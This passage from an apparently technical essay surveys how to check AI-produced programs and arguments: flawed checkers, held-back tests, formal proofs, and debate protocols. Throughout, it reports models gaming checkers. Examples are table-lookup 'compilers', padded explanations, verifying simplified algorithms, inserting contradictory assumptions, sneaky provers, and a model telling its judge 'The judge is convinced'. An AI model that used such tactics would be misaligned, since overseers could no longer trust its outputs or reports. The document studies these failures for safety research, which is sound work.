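If outputs have adapted to one checker, developers can switch to another. Egashira and colleagues alternated their flawed checker with a correct one. In the cases where accuracy had levelled off too early, using the correct checker once every ten steps mostly fixed the problem. In the case where accuracy had collapsed, this schedule only delayed the collapse, but using the correct checker once every two steps prevented it.

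But the models usually kept the trick and learned to combine it with correct arithmetic, so they did well under both checkers. The flawed checker ended up accepting almost every wrong answer the models still gave, so an approver who later relied on it alone would have had almost no protection.

A single correction is also unlikely to last. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of checkers for robots, points out that training changes the outputs that the checker will see next, so a correction based on the old outputs can stop working after another round of training. In *Gaia2*, an extra check on the style of outputs stopped the trick with complex code, but that trick was already known and had an obvious sign.

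A longer deadline is the closest thing to a correct checker for slow instances. Developers could run a random sample of their timeouts for an hour instead of 30 seconds to see whether flawed programs are collecting among them, at least among those that finish within the hour. The remaining timeouts would still have to score low, because the checker won't finish some formulas even in a year.

### Holding a checker back

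Developers can also keep one checker out of training and use it only to measure the result. Mahmoud and colleagues did this with the three stronger judges, and also tested the medical model on a separate set of health questions. When the weak judge was used for training, the model's score on those questions peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The training reward was still rising, so without the separate test the developers would have had no reason to stop.

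Something similar happens when an agent repeatedly revises one program until it passes. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 30 large tasks, from a 1,500-line parser to an operating-system kernel of about 110,000 lines. The agents could see tests of individual features but not the tests that combined those features. They passed nearly all the visible tests but did much worse on the hidden ones. In the worst tenth of runs, the gap between the two pass rates grew by about 27 percentage points with every tenfold increase in program size. One agent wrote a 2,900-line "compiler" that just looked up the test inputs in a table.

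A held-back checker can also expose faulty specifications. Bai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *VeriScale*, had a language model write wrong programs that exploited weak specifications, then used those programs to build much larger sets of tests. The share of GPT-5.5's specifications that passed fell from 68.8% with the original tests to 44.4% with the new ones, and the share of its programs that passed fell from 96.8% to 86.2%.

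The held-back checker loses its value if developers use it to choose between versions of a producer. If they train 20 versions and release the one that scores best on the held-back tests, they have optimised against those tests, though only weakly. The held-back checker also has to have different weaknesses from the training checker. A second solver may time out on the same formulas, and a second proof checker will accept the same empty specifications.

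Developers can test a checker before training against it. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) trained a model to explain the decisions of access-control rules. These rules are simple enough for a computer to work out exactly which facts mattered. One flawed checker tested whether the facts in an explanation were enough to settle the decision, but ignored irrelevant ones. The model learned to pad its explanations with irrelevant facts. Its score from the flawed checker ended at 0.940, while its true score fell from 0.731 to 0.667.

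Arunkumar and colleagues could have expected this, because the flawed checker preferred the worse of two explanations 21% of the time before training and tended to score explanations too highly. Such comparisons are more informative than the overall error rate, which Egashira and colleagues found to be a poor predictor of training's effects. Developers could test timeouts the same way, by pairing slow outputs with ordinary ones and checking which score higher.

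### Rewarding outputs that are easy to check

Developers can reward outputs that a weak checker can follow, as well as discouraging timeouts. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) did this with a training game between language models in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*. A small "verifier" learned to predict whether a solution was correct. The researchers rewarded a "helpful" prover for correct solutions that the verifier accepted, and a "sneaky" prover for incorrect solutions that the verifier accepted. They repeated the training so that the verifier kept learning from new attempts to fool it.

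The helpful prover became more accurate and the verifier became harder to fool. People with limited time also got better at judging the helpful prover's solutions, even though the only checker in training was a small model. But they got worse at judging the sneaky prover's. So the same game can make honest outputs easier to check and also train a model to write convincing wrong ones.

Rewarding easily checked outputs can also make a producer less accurate, an effect known as the *legibility tax*. In the selection model, suppose half of a producer's outputs are ambitious designs, which are correct 80% of the time, but the checker can prove only half of the correct ones before the deadline. The other half are simple designs, which are correct 60% of the time, and the checker always proves the correct ones. If a proof earns a reward of 1 and anything else earns 0, the ambitious designs average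 0.4 and the simple ones 0.6. After ten rounds, about 98% of outputs are simple. The share of outputs with a proof has risen from 50% to about 60%, but the share that are correct has fallen from 70% to about 60%.

This training helps an approver who refuses anything unproved, because that approver would have rejected the extra correct outputs, but it leaves a user who would have accepted the ambitious designs without a proof worse off.

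*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) tries to avoid the legibility tax by splitting the work between two models. One solves the problem and doesn't change during training. The other, the translator, learns to rewrite the solution so that it is easier to check. In experiments, the solutions became easier to follow without losing accuracy, though the researchers judged this only qualitatively and left human studies for later.

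The same division could work for programs. One model would write an ambitious program, and another would rewrite it so that a solver can check its parts one at a time. The approver would check and run the rewritten version, so a translation mistake that broke the specification would show up as a flaw or a missing proof. But if the specification required only a nonnegative answer, the translator could earn its reward by replacing the whole program with one that returns 0.

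## Whether AI-produced programs resemble the easy instances

Training could make AI-written programs either easier or harder to check than human-written ones. Checking many programs of both kinds would test this directly, but the largest verification project of 2026 dealt mainly with human-written code.

### Proofs for 123 open-source libraries

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) describes how the company's model Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. Anthropic worked with Theorem, a formal-methods company. The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests open-source software by *fuzzing*, or running programs on huge numbers of partly random inputs and watching for crashes.

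A fuzz test calls a library through an *entry point*, a short program that takes a string of bytes and passes it to the library. The proofs cover 239 entry points, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). They show that the compiled program exits normally on every input under 64 MB, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion. The number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits, so fuzzing can try only a negligible share of them.

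OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian-language report, explains that the team automatically converted the existing fuzz tests into formal statements, which served as the specifications. Claude then wrote proofs of those statements for the proof assistant Rocq.

A proof can cover so many inputs because it doesn't have to follow each run. Suppose a library reads a file of L bytes in a loop, and i is the position of the next byte, starting at 0. The loop stops when i = L, and otherwise reads byte i and adds 1 to i. If i ≤ L at the start of a round and the loop hasn't stopped, then i < L. The read is therefore inside the file, and i is still at most L afterwards. A statement that stays true from one round to the next, like "i ≤ L", is a *loop invariant*. This one lets a two-sentence argument cover a loop of 64 million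 rounds, whereas bounded model checking would need a copy of the program's variables for every round. If a bug sometimes made the loop add 2, i could jump past L and the program would keep reading past the end of the file, so the invariant would be false and couldn't be used in a proof.

OpenNET and Smith (2026), in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, both put the proofs at about 180 million lines in total. A compiled program of 18,000 machine instructions took about 600,000 lines of proof, or 33 per instruction. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, gives a total of a billion lines, so the ratio is only rough.

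For comparison, the seL4 kernel has about 19 lines of proof per line of C, and Donaldson puts the verified compiler CompCert at just over five lines of proof per line of compiler code. A line of C usually becomes several instructions, and those older proofs establish far more than the absence of crashes. Claude's proofs are therefore very long for what they prove, but that matters less when one machine writes them and another checks them.

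How fast proofs grow with the size of the statement matters more than how long they are. Donaldson cites a study of seL4 and other large projects in which proof length grew roughly with the square of statement size, so a statement ten times as large would need a proof about a hundred times as long. That is a lot more work, but quadratic growth is far slower than the exponential growth of resolution proofs for the pigeonhole formulas. However, the study could only include finished proofs.

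While building the proofs, Claude also found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed and wrote fixes for them. One was a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library that reads XML files. When code has a bug like this, a proof can succeed only after someone fixes the code or narrows the specification.

### What the proofs leave out

This strongly supports the view that practical instances are easy. Most of these libraries' authors weren't writing for a proof assistant, yet a machine found proofs that their code doesn't crash. But to estimate how common easy instances are, we would need to know how many entry points Claude tried and failed on, in addition to the 239 finished proofs. The libraries had also been fuzzed, which removed many bugs that a new program would still contain.

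The property is also weak, since a program that ignored its input and exited at once would satisfy it. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) points out that logic bugs, which are violations of a program's implicit rules for how it should behave, rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect. Claude did prove a stronger property of one piece of human-written code, the Linux kernel's version of the compression library zlib. OpenNET reports a proof that this code follows the published standard for the format.

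All the no-crash proofs are about a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor running Linux. RISC-V is an open processor design with a relatively simple set of instructions. The model leaves out multithreaded programs, libraries loaded while a program is running, and hardware faults. Most computers use other processors, and compiling a library for one of those produces different machine code, which needs its own proof.

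*Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes such a proof for x86, which is harder to model but much more widely used. The proof covers everything a Linux process does while it runs one complete x86 program. AI models worked on it with guidance from human experts.

Both projects verified machine code instead of source code, which is an advantage because their proofs hold even if the compiler has bugs. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes fuzzing a verified version of zlib and finding a buffer overflow in the Lean runtime, the supporting code that every compiled Lean program relies on. The proof was about the zlib code and didn't cover the runtime, as a proof about the whole compiled program would have had to.

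### Programs that AI systems wrote and proved

One part of the October project did concern an AI-written program. OpenNET describes an interpreter for a subset of Python, written in Rust, with a formal proof in a tool called Verus that it behaves like CPython, the standard Python interpreter. The team then ran more than 1.7 million random programs in both interpreters. The results agreed in 99.95% of cases, and the roughly 850 disagreements were known edge cases. The test was worth running because the proof relies on a formal description of CPython's behavior, and that description could be wrong.

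So an AI system can write a fairly complicated program that has a manageable proof. But this is a single program, written to be verified, with one of the most familiar designs in computing. It is weak evidence about programs that an AI system writes without a proof in mind.

zkSecurity describes another project that combines the two jobs. AI agents write programs directly in RISC-V assembly language and prove them correct in Lean. The programs are meant for machines that produce a cryptographic proof of what they computed. When a program there has a bug, the public record consists mostly of meaningless-looking numbers, so finding out what went wrong may be impossible.

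An AI system can also make a proof easy by proving something about a simplified version of the program. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) discusses how the head of Anthropic's Claude Code team asked a model to describe an existing software package in Lean and look for problems. This produced 16 sets of fixes for bugs and race conditions (errors that depend on the timing of events). Tolmach and Klaus call this an excellent way of finding bugs, but it doesn't establish that the code is correct, because a proof about the Lean description applies to the code only as far as the two match.

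### Success rates on benchmarks

In *ALGOVERI*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked language models to write 77 textbook algorithms and prove them correct. Each task had equivalent specifications in Dafny, Verus and Lean. The models received the verifier's error messages and could revise their work, for up to 8 rounds with GPT-5.3 Codex and 15 with Gemini-3 Flash. A language model then judged whether each verified program used the requested algorithm. The table gives the number of tasks out of 77.

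| Verifier | GPT-5.3 Codex, verified | Also the right algorithm | Gemini-3 Flash, verified | Also the right algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 38 | 33 | 43 | 31 |
| Verus | 11 | 9 | 20 | 19 |
| Lean | 18 | 9 | 7 | 6 |

A model can fail to verify a program because the program is hard to prove correct or because the model doesn't know the tool well, so a failure alone doesn't show that the instance is hard. On the same set of tasks, Gemini-3 Flash verified 43 in Dafny and only 7 in Lean. In Verus, models often got stuck trying to write code that the tool could parse. In Lean, they had trouble finding the right proof steps and sometimes cited lemmas that don't exist.

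Some tasks were hard because of the programs themselves. A red-black tree, for example, stores sorted data and stays balanced by colouring each node red or black, with the same number of black nodes on every path down from the root. It is fairly easy to prove that one local rearrangement keeps the data in order, but much harder to prove that a whole insertion keeps the tree balanced, because the proof has to cover the entire tree. This fits the solver scaling study, where checks stayed fast when each part of a design needed little information from the rest.

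The rates are already out of date. Ma and colleagues' trained model reached 93.5% on a different Dafny benchmark by October 2026. In *Agentic Proving for Program Verification*, Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) found that Claude Code wrote arguably valid specifications for 98.8% of the problems in CLEVER, a Lean benchmark, though writing a specification is a different task from proving that a program meets it.

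The models' ways of passing verification may be more lasting evidence. Besides inserting contradictory assumptions, they often verified a simpler algorithm than the one in the task. One example is union-find, which tracks which items belong to the same group. Each item points towards a representative of its group, and a refinement called path compression shortens these chains whenever the program follows them, which makes later searches faster. It also makes the proof harder, because looking up an item now changes the data. Models left the refinement out and verified the slower version. So models may favour easy instances even when nobody asks them to, and the lost speed would be a kind of legibility tax.

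An approver most needs to know about programs that seem to work but are hard to prove correct. *Ai coding benchmarks need proofs not just tests* calls this the "prover-limited zone", in which a program passes its tests but the prover reaches no machine-checked verdict within the budget. It would be useful to measure how many of a given producer's programs fall in this zone, though the result would also depend on how good the prover is.

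### When renaming a variable breaks a proof

Even a program that resembles an easy one may not be easy to check. Dafny and similar tools pass their proof obligations to an *SMT solver*, which extends the methods of SAT solvers to numbers, arrays and other kinds of data. These solvers cause the instability mentioned earlier, in which a harmless edit makes a proof time out.

Much of the instability comes from rules that apply to infinitely many things. Suppose a solver knows that decrypt(encrypt(x)) = x for every message x, and has to prove that if encrypt(a) = encrypt(b), then a = b. It can't apply the rule to every possible message, so it waits until it sees an expression that matches a pattern called a *trigger*. If the trigger is encrypt(x), the solver notices encrypt(a) and encrypt(b), applies the rule to both, and gets

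a = decrypt(encrypt(a)) = decrypt(encrypt(b)) = b.

If the trigger is decrypt(encrypt(x)), nothing in the question matches it, so the solver never uses the rule and fails to prove a statement that has a one-line proof.

In a real program, thousands of expressions may match a rule, and each use of a rule can create new expressions that trigger other rules. Whether the solver finishes can depend on which matches it tries first, and renaming a variable or reordering a few statements can change that.

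Donaldson reports that Amazon's cloud division, which helped develop Dafny, named instability as one of the things that held back the tool's adoption. The delayed deployments described earlier came after instability had grown with the codebase. Some growth is to be expected as proofs are added. If each proof independently has a one in a thousand chance of breaking after an edit, an edit breaks at least one of 100 proofs about 10% of the time, but at least one of 2,000 proofs about 86% of the time.

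Donaldson had a similar experience with GPUVerify, a tool he helped build to check programs for graphics processors. Switching solvers could change the running time dramatically, and simplifying a program sometimes made it much slower to verify. The solvers' unpredictability limited the tool more than the size of the programs did.

Instability weakens any argument that AI-written code will be easy to check because it looks like human code, since a solver can finish in time on one program and time out on another that differs only in its variable names. But it also means that some timeouts have little to do with how hard the program is to verify, and an approver can safely retry with different names or solver settings. Donaldson expects AI agents to be good at this tedious work. They could watch for proofs that break, then adjust the solver's options, the triggers or the invariants until the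 proofs succeed again.

### Proofs get cheaper, state spaces don't get smaller

Donaldson considers the frontier models of late 2025 a turning point for writing proofs. With AI assistance, he quickly completed a sizeable proof in Lean, which he had never used before. But he points out that AI doesn't reduce the number of states a model checker has to explore. A system of ten components with ten states each has up to 10^10 combined states, and one with twenty such components has up to 10^20.

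Model checkers avoid some of this growth by exploiting regularity. If ten identical components all communicate with one another, swapping any two of them changes nothing important, so the checker can treat up to 10!, or about 3.6 million, arrangements as one. The reduction is only about a factor of ten if the components form a ring, and there is none if every component is different. An AI system that tuned each component for its place in the design might make the design faster, but the checker could no longer exploit the symmetry.

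GPUVerify relied on a shortcut of this kind. Thousands of threads run the same program on a graphics processor, and a *data race* occurs when two of them use the same memory location without coordinating and at least one writes to it. Since a race involves two threads, the tool checked one arbitrary pair and made only loose assumptions about the others. This worked for most programs, but it raised false alarms when a program's safety depended on values that other threads had written.

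An invariant can also make the number of states irrelevant, as in the file-reading loop. AI systems may be very good at finding invariants, but a program has a simple one only if there is a simple reason it works.

### Reasons to expect easy or hard programs

The main reason to expect easy programs is that language models learned to program from human code, so they tend to write short functions and use familiar algorithms. AI agents that maintain their own code also benefit from modularity, much as people do. A producer that has to supply a proof with its program, as in proof-carrying code, has a further reason to choose a design that it can write a proof for.

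However, a correct program may still be hard to prove correct. *Interactive theorem proving is not adversarially robust*, a LessWrong forum post, warns that AI-written formal models can be right yet very hard to prove anything about, because their structure doesn't suit the prover. For example, it is often easy to reason about a list from one end in a prover and difficult from the other, so an experienced user writes the code to suit.

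Optimisation can cause the same trouble. Suppose one function sums a list by adding the first number to the sum of the rest, and another keeps a running total that starts at 0. We want to prove that the sum of lists A and B joined together is the sum of A plus the sum of B. For the first function, the proof can go through A one number at a time. For the second, the same proof fails after one step, because the claim is about totals that start at 0 and the total now starts at A's first number. The prover needs a more general fact, that starting from t gives t plus the result of starting from 0.

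An optimiser would choose the second function, which doesn't have to store a long chain of unfinished additions. The missing fact is easy to supply here, but a large program with thousands of less familiar optimisations might need thousands of such facts, some of which could be hard to find.

Gavran (2026) argues in *The Case Against Formal Verification, 50 Years Later* that we don't fully understand the programs AI agents write, so we need other ways to make sure those programs are correct. Human programs may have stayed easy to verify partly because people had to understand them. If nobody has to understand a program, its design is no longer under that pressure.

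The reasons to expect easy instances look stronger for ordinary programs in familiar languages, since today's models mostly imitate human designs. These reasons are much weaker for code that an AI system has heavily optimised for speed or size, and for very large systems that no person has read.

### An experiment that would settle it

None of the projects described here compares AI-written and human-written programs for the same tasks. An experiment to do so could work like this:

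1. Experts write 200 new specifications and review one another's, since even published benchmarks contain errors. Zhao and colleagues cite a report of faulty specifications in 10% of one.
2. Programmers write a program for each specification without AI help.
3. An AI system writes three programs for each. For one it only has to meet the specification, for another it aims for the greatest possible speed, and for the last it aims for an easy proof.
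4. The researchers make 20 copies of every program with different variable names and statement orders, and use the median checking time, so that instability doesn't swamp the result.
5. Several checkers run on all the programs with the same time limit, at increasing input sizes.

Sound and flawed programs would need separate comparisons, because proving a program sound is difficult in a different way from finding a hidden flaw. If an AI system writes the proofs, it should come from a different developer than the system that wrote the programs, because models may find programs in their own style easier to reason about.

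Only tasks where the checker times out on exactly one of the two programs would distinguish the two sources. Suppose this happens in 30 of the 200 tasks, and in 22 of those the checker times out on the AI-written program. If both sources were equally hard to check, a split at least that uneven would occur less than 2% of the time.

Comparing the three kinds of AI-written program with each other would be as informative as comparing AI-written programs with those written by people. If only the fast versions caused many timeouts, an approver could avoid most of the problem by accepting slower programs. If the ordinary versions also caused many timeouts, but the versions written to be easy to prove didn't, the approver would have to ask for provable designs from the start.

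## Outputs without a formal specification

Every task in such an experiment would need a formal specification, and much of the work people give AI systems has none. Nobody knows how to write a formula that is unsatisfiable exactly when a plan to reorganise a hospital is sound, or when a review of medical research reaches the right conclusion.

People can often judge small steps, though. A doctor who couldn't assess a 500-page plan might still know whether one ward needs two nurses at night. Theorists therefore model human judgement as an *oracle*, a black box that answers one short question at a time, and treat the argument for a plan as a long computation that sometimes queries it. Approving the plan based on that argument means claiming that no important step is wrong. A wrong step is equivalent to a flaw in a formally specified output, and can be just as hard to find.

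### Settling a long argument at one step

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes having a second AI system look for the wrong step. The two systems take turns making short statements about a question, and a human judges which gave the most true and useful information.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a large change to a program. The reviewing system reports that one function returns the wrong value on a certain input. The coding system traces the function on that input, and the reviewing system disputes one step, a call to a library. The coding system cites the library's documentation, and the reviewing system replies that the installed version is different from the documented one. The judge then only has to look up which version is installed.

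In a debate about the output of a circuit with 2^20 gates (about a million), the judge has to read only 23 bits. Alice writes down the value of every gate, and Bob names one gate whose value doesn't follow from its inputs. The judge reads the gate's number, which takes 20 bits, and Alice's values for its output and two inputs, which take 3 more. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) prove in *Debate is efficient with your time* that, for any problem debate can efficiently decide, the number of bits the judge needs to read grows only with the logarithm of the input's length.

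If the debaters have unlimited computing power, those problems include everything in NP and coNP. To test the claim that a program has no flaw, the judge would ask Bob for an input on which it fails, then run the program on that input. If Bob named none, the judge could approve the program without a proof, even if NP ≠ coNP. But this works only because Bob's unlimited computing power lets him find any flaw. With realistic computing power, he couldn't find the flaw in the earlier program that fails only on the factors of one 600-digit number.

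### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

In *Debate update*, Elizabeth Barnes and Christiano reported that this problem also arises in ordinary language. They had people debate physics questions in front of human judges, and found that a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. They called this the *obfuscated arguments problem*. Both debaters know that the conclusion is wrong, but neither knows which of the many steps contains the error.

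Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit product of two primes. A dishonest debater arguing that it is prime picks a number X and makes two claims, that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and that it has none above X. The honest debater can run a fast test showing that the number isn't prime, so one of the claims must be false, but identifying which one requires knowing something about where the factors are. If the honest debater guesses, the dishonest one splits the chosen range in two and the problem repeats.

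Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would fool anyone for long, since a judge could learn that factoring is hard and distrust arguments that depend on it. The physics arguments were harder to tell apart from honest ones. To build one, a debater picks a relevant subclaim that is probably true if the debater's answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if the answer is wrong, then argues that the subclaim supports the answer. After many such steps, several of the subclaims are probably false, but no one knows which, and the debater can use them to defend a false answer.

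The judge can't reject every long argument in which one mistake would be fatal, because some honest arguments are also like this. One honest argument about icebergs had about 30 steps when less than half of it was written out. If the full argument had 60 steps and the judge were 99% sure of each, the chance that all were right would be about 55%, assuming independent errors.

Barnes and Christiano concluded that debate can be trusted only when the debaters have enough computing power to find a flaw if there is one. In complexity terms, polynomial-time debaters can establish only conclusions in MA, a version of NP with a randomised checker. An approver who turned to debate because some true claims have no short proof would therefore still have that problem.

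### Writing out every step

One response is to make the person or system presenting the argument write out every step. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2024) proved that debaters then no longer need unlimited computing power. If solving the problem takes T steps, the honest debater needs time proportional to about T log T, and wins even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements doesn't grow with T, so a person checking a contract drafted by an AI system would read a fixed number of sentences, however long the contract is.

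The honest debater can do this because every step is written out. Bob can go through the steps one at a time, predict how a human would judge each, and point to the first wrong one. The paper also covers human judgements that vary at random, and its main theorem for that case has a machine-checked proof in Lean.

The difficulty is the length of the written argument. An AI system may reach a conclusion in a few steps by using concepts that people lack, and each of those steps may take many more to justify to a person. If the human version grows as the cube of the AI version, a thousand steps become a billion. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that the human version can be too long for the AI to produce, so the debaters have to break the problem into parts and write out only the disputed ones. This makes obfuscated arguments possible again.

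### Making the critic estimate instead of search

In *prover-estimator debate*, Bob no longer has to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, defends an answer, and Bob, the estimator, says how likely various claims are:

1. Alice answers the question, and Bob gives a probability for each possible answer.
2. Alice lists subclaims that together settle the question.
3. Bob gives probabilities for every combination of true and false subclaims.
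4. Alice picks one subclaim and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high, too low or about right.
5. They repeat steps 2 to 4 on that subclaim until they reach a question that a human can judge.

Alice earns points if she correctly predicts whether Bob's estimate for a claim is higher or lower than his estimates for its subclaims imply or, in the last round, than the human's judgement. She loses points if she is wrong. She also gets a small reward at the start if her answer matches a random draw from Bob's first estimate.

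Suppose Alice supports a false conclusion with ten subclaims, exactly one of which is false, and neither debater can tell which. In the original kind of debate, Bob would have to pick one to attack and would be wrong nine times out of ten. Now he can say that exactly one is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one. Each subclaim then has a 90% chance of being true, but the conclusion has no chance of being true, as Bob already believed. Whichever subclaim Alice picks is probably true, so Bob's estimate is off by only 0.1. If she hides the flaw again in the next round, he is off by about 0.01, so she can't gain much from his errors.

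Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two results about Alice's average payoff. Here d is the number of rounds, ρ is a number that measures how fragile the argument is, and η is an error that Bob can shrink by using more computing power:

- An honest Alice who can answer every subclaim, and whose argument is no more fragile than ρ allows, can earn at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on almost every question.
- For any strategy Alice uses, there is a Bob who limits her to P/ρ^(d+1) + η, where P is the share of questions she answers correctly.

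Training that maximises Alice's payoff should therefore make her answer most questions correctly. The guarantee holds only on average over the training questions, so she may still get a few wrong. An approver who needs a particular plan to be safe would have less assurance from this than from a proof.

The second result also shows only that a suitable Bob exists. The procedure that constructs him requires the true answers at every step, so nobody can run it on a question whose answer is unknown. Bob's size includes a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims in each round. This factor is 64 for two subclaims and about a billion for ten.

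### Whether real arguments are stable

The condition on Alice's argument is called *ρ-stability*. It has to hold at every point the debate might reach:

For every ε > 0, if each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε.

Suppose 200 of 300 studies find that a drug works, and the conclusion is that most of the studies find this. Overturning 50 of the 200 would remove the majority. If we pick those 50 at random, each favourable study is overturned with probability 1/4 and the conclusion fails every time, so ρ must be at least 4. No other way of overturning studies requires a larger ρ, so ρ = 4 is enough.

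A chain of 300 steps that must all be right is much more fragile. If we pick one step at random and make it wrong, each step fails with probability 1/300 but the conclusion always fails, so ρ = 300. Bob could exploit this by doubting every step very slightly, with almost no penalty, until the whole argument looked false.

A low ρ also makes training faster. Suppose each claim rests on 12 pieces of evidence, 8 of them favourable, and the debate has five levels. As with the drug, ρ is 4. Developers would need on the order of 4^5 debates, or about 1,000, to get a useful training signal. If Bob picked subclaims at random, they would need about 12^5, or 250,000.

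Stability is an assumption that real arguments are not worst-case. It resembles the view that practical instances are easy, but being wrong about it has different consequences. If an argument is unstable, an honest Alice may lose and the approver may miss a good plan, but the limit on a dishonest Alice still holds. The protocol therefore handles unstable arguments much as a cautious approver handles timeouts.

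Brown-Cohen and colleagues support the assumption by appealing to reasoning in empirical science and law, where a conclusion usually rests on many uncertain pieces of evidence. They add that people should distrust any argument that depends very precisely on many imprecise judgements. That is a good reason to demand stable arguments, but it doesn't show that AI systems can supply them. They don't measure ρ for real arguments, and the long honest arguments in the physics debates are evidence that stable ones can be hard to find.

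*Computational Complexity Theory*, the UK AI Security Institute's list of research problems, acknowledges that most real computations will have at least one unstable point. For example, if an AI system misinterprets a vague question before it gathers evidence, no amount of evidence will help. The institute asks whether adding redundancy could make unstable arguments stable, as error-correcting codes do for unreliable hardware. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest using machine-checked proofs for mathematical subclaims and debate for the rest.

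The institute also worries about evidence that only looks independent. If all 200 favourable studies used one dataset with a 5% chance of being corrupt, the conclusion would have about a 5% chance of failing for that reason. This is well within the 4 × 5% that stability allows, because the definition covers errors that occur together. But a judge who treated the studies as 200 separate confirmations would be far too confident. An earlier version of the theorem was wrong because it defined stability in terms of conditional probabilities. Three researchers found and corrected the error.

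### Judges who make the same mistakes

These theorems all assume that a human answers small questions correctly, or at least correctly on average. But people make systematic mistakes, and a debater could learn to steer toward the questions they get wrong. Wentworth's point about adversaries also applies when the checker is a person.

Learned judges have the same weakness. *On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2025) studies how to learn a checker for step-by-step reasoning from examples. A checker that is accurate on randomly chosen arguments gives no guarantee if the system being checked can revise each rejected step and try again until something passes. The paper therefore defines a stronger kind of checker that, on most problems, accepts no faulty argument. If it only has to accept a few standard solutions to each problem, the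 number of training problems needed grows with the logarithm of the number of candidate checkers. If it has to accept most correct solutions, including unfamiliar ones, the number needed can grow in proportion to the number of candidates.

In Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues' *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), 369 people read AI-written debates about detective stories and decided who was guilty. In some debates, one side used a rhetorical trick, such as needless jargon, extra length or a logical fallacy. The tricks moved verdicts toward that side by 8.6 percentage points on average, whether or not that side was right. This result may overstate the danger, because the researchers kept only tricks that had swayed at least one language model and left the other side's speeches unchanged, so the opponent could not point out the trick.

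The main reply to the objection is that an opponent can warn the judge. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester et al., 2026) reports experiments on unfamiliar scientific and technological topics with 507 people, chosen so that about half began with a false belief about the topic. Talking to a single AI adviser, which argued for either the right or the wrong answer, didn't help. Reading a debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, but people still chose the wrong one of two answers more than 40% of the time.

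Among AI judges, accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4% for GPT-5.2 but fell from 85.3% to 78.9% for Claude Sonnet 4, though the fall could be due to chance. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) found that in 14 of 20 settings, at least 70% of AI judges' errors were approvals of wrong answers, the more dangerous kind of error for an approver.

An opponent also seems to help during training. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), a model trained without an opponent learned to influence its judge by impersonation and by writing remarks such as "The judge is convinced". When the judge was deliberately weakened, letting the first debater answer its critic raised accuracy almost to the level the normal judge reached without that extra turn. This suggests that debate can make up for some of a judge's weakness, but doesn't show that debate can correct a mistake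 the judge makes every time.

Another reply is to use several judges. Carro and colleagues found that weighted voting among people raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%, their best result, but none of the group methods significantly helped AI judges. The likely reason is that the best judges share most of their mistakes, as *SLMJury* (2026) found in a test of small language models. The best jury of three in that test was right 89.61% of the time, only 0.06 percentage points more than the best single judge. The UK AI Security Institute warns that people's biases are also highly correlated. It lists as an open problem whether Bob could keep questions that exploit those biases from reaching the judge.

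Researchers also need to know whether judges reject bad arguments for the right reason. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) provides test sets in which experts marked the errors in long solutions to problems in fields such as medicine, mathematics and programming. One set contains arguments that are right about whether a program works but wrong about its errors. A debater that won with such arguments would look honest in a test that recorded only the verdict.

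### Checking for a reason instead of a proof

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) looks for explanations that a machine can check, even if people may not understand them. Its work starts from a principle proposed by the mathematician Timothy Gowers, that if an apparently outrageous coincidence happens in mathematics, there is a reason for it. ARC's *A computational no-coincidence principle* turns this into a precise conjecture about circuits.

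The circuits are *reversible*, meaning every gate can be undone, so different inputs always give different outputs. Each circuit has 3n input bits and 3n output bits. A circuit has property P if no input ending in n zeros produces an output ending in n zeros. In the terms used for artifacts, P is the specification, and an input that violates it is a flaw.

A circuit is very unlikely to have this property by chance. There are 2^(2n) inputs that end in n zeros, and if the circuit behaves like a random shuffling of its inputs, each has a 2^(−n) chance of producing an output that does too. The probability that none of them does is about

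(1 − 2^(−n))^(2^(2n)) ≈ e^(−2^n).

With n = 10, about a million inputs end in ten zeros, and we would expect about 1,024 of them to break the rule. The probability that none does is about 10^−445.

Some circuits do have the property, for an obvious reason. If a circuit flips every bit, an input that ends in zeros gives an output that ends in ones. The conjecture is that there is always some reason of this sort, and that a fast checker could confirm it. More exactly, there is a polynomial-time checker V that reads a circuit C and a piece of advice π, such that:

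- For every circuit with property P, some advice of polynomial length makes V accept.
- For 99% of random circuits, no advice makes V accept.

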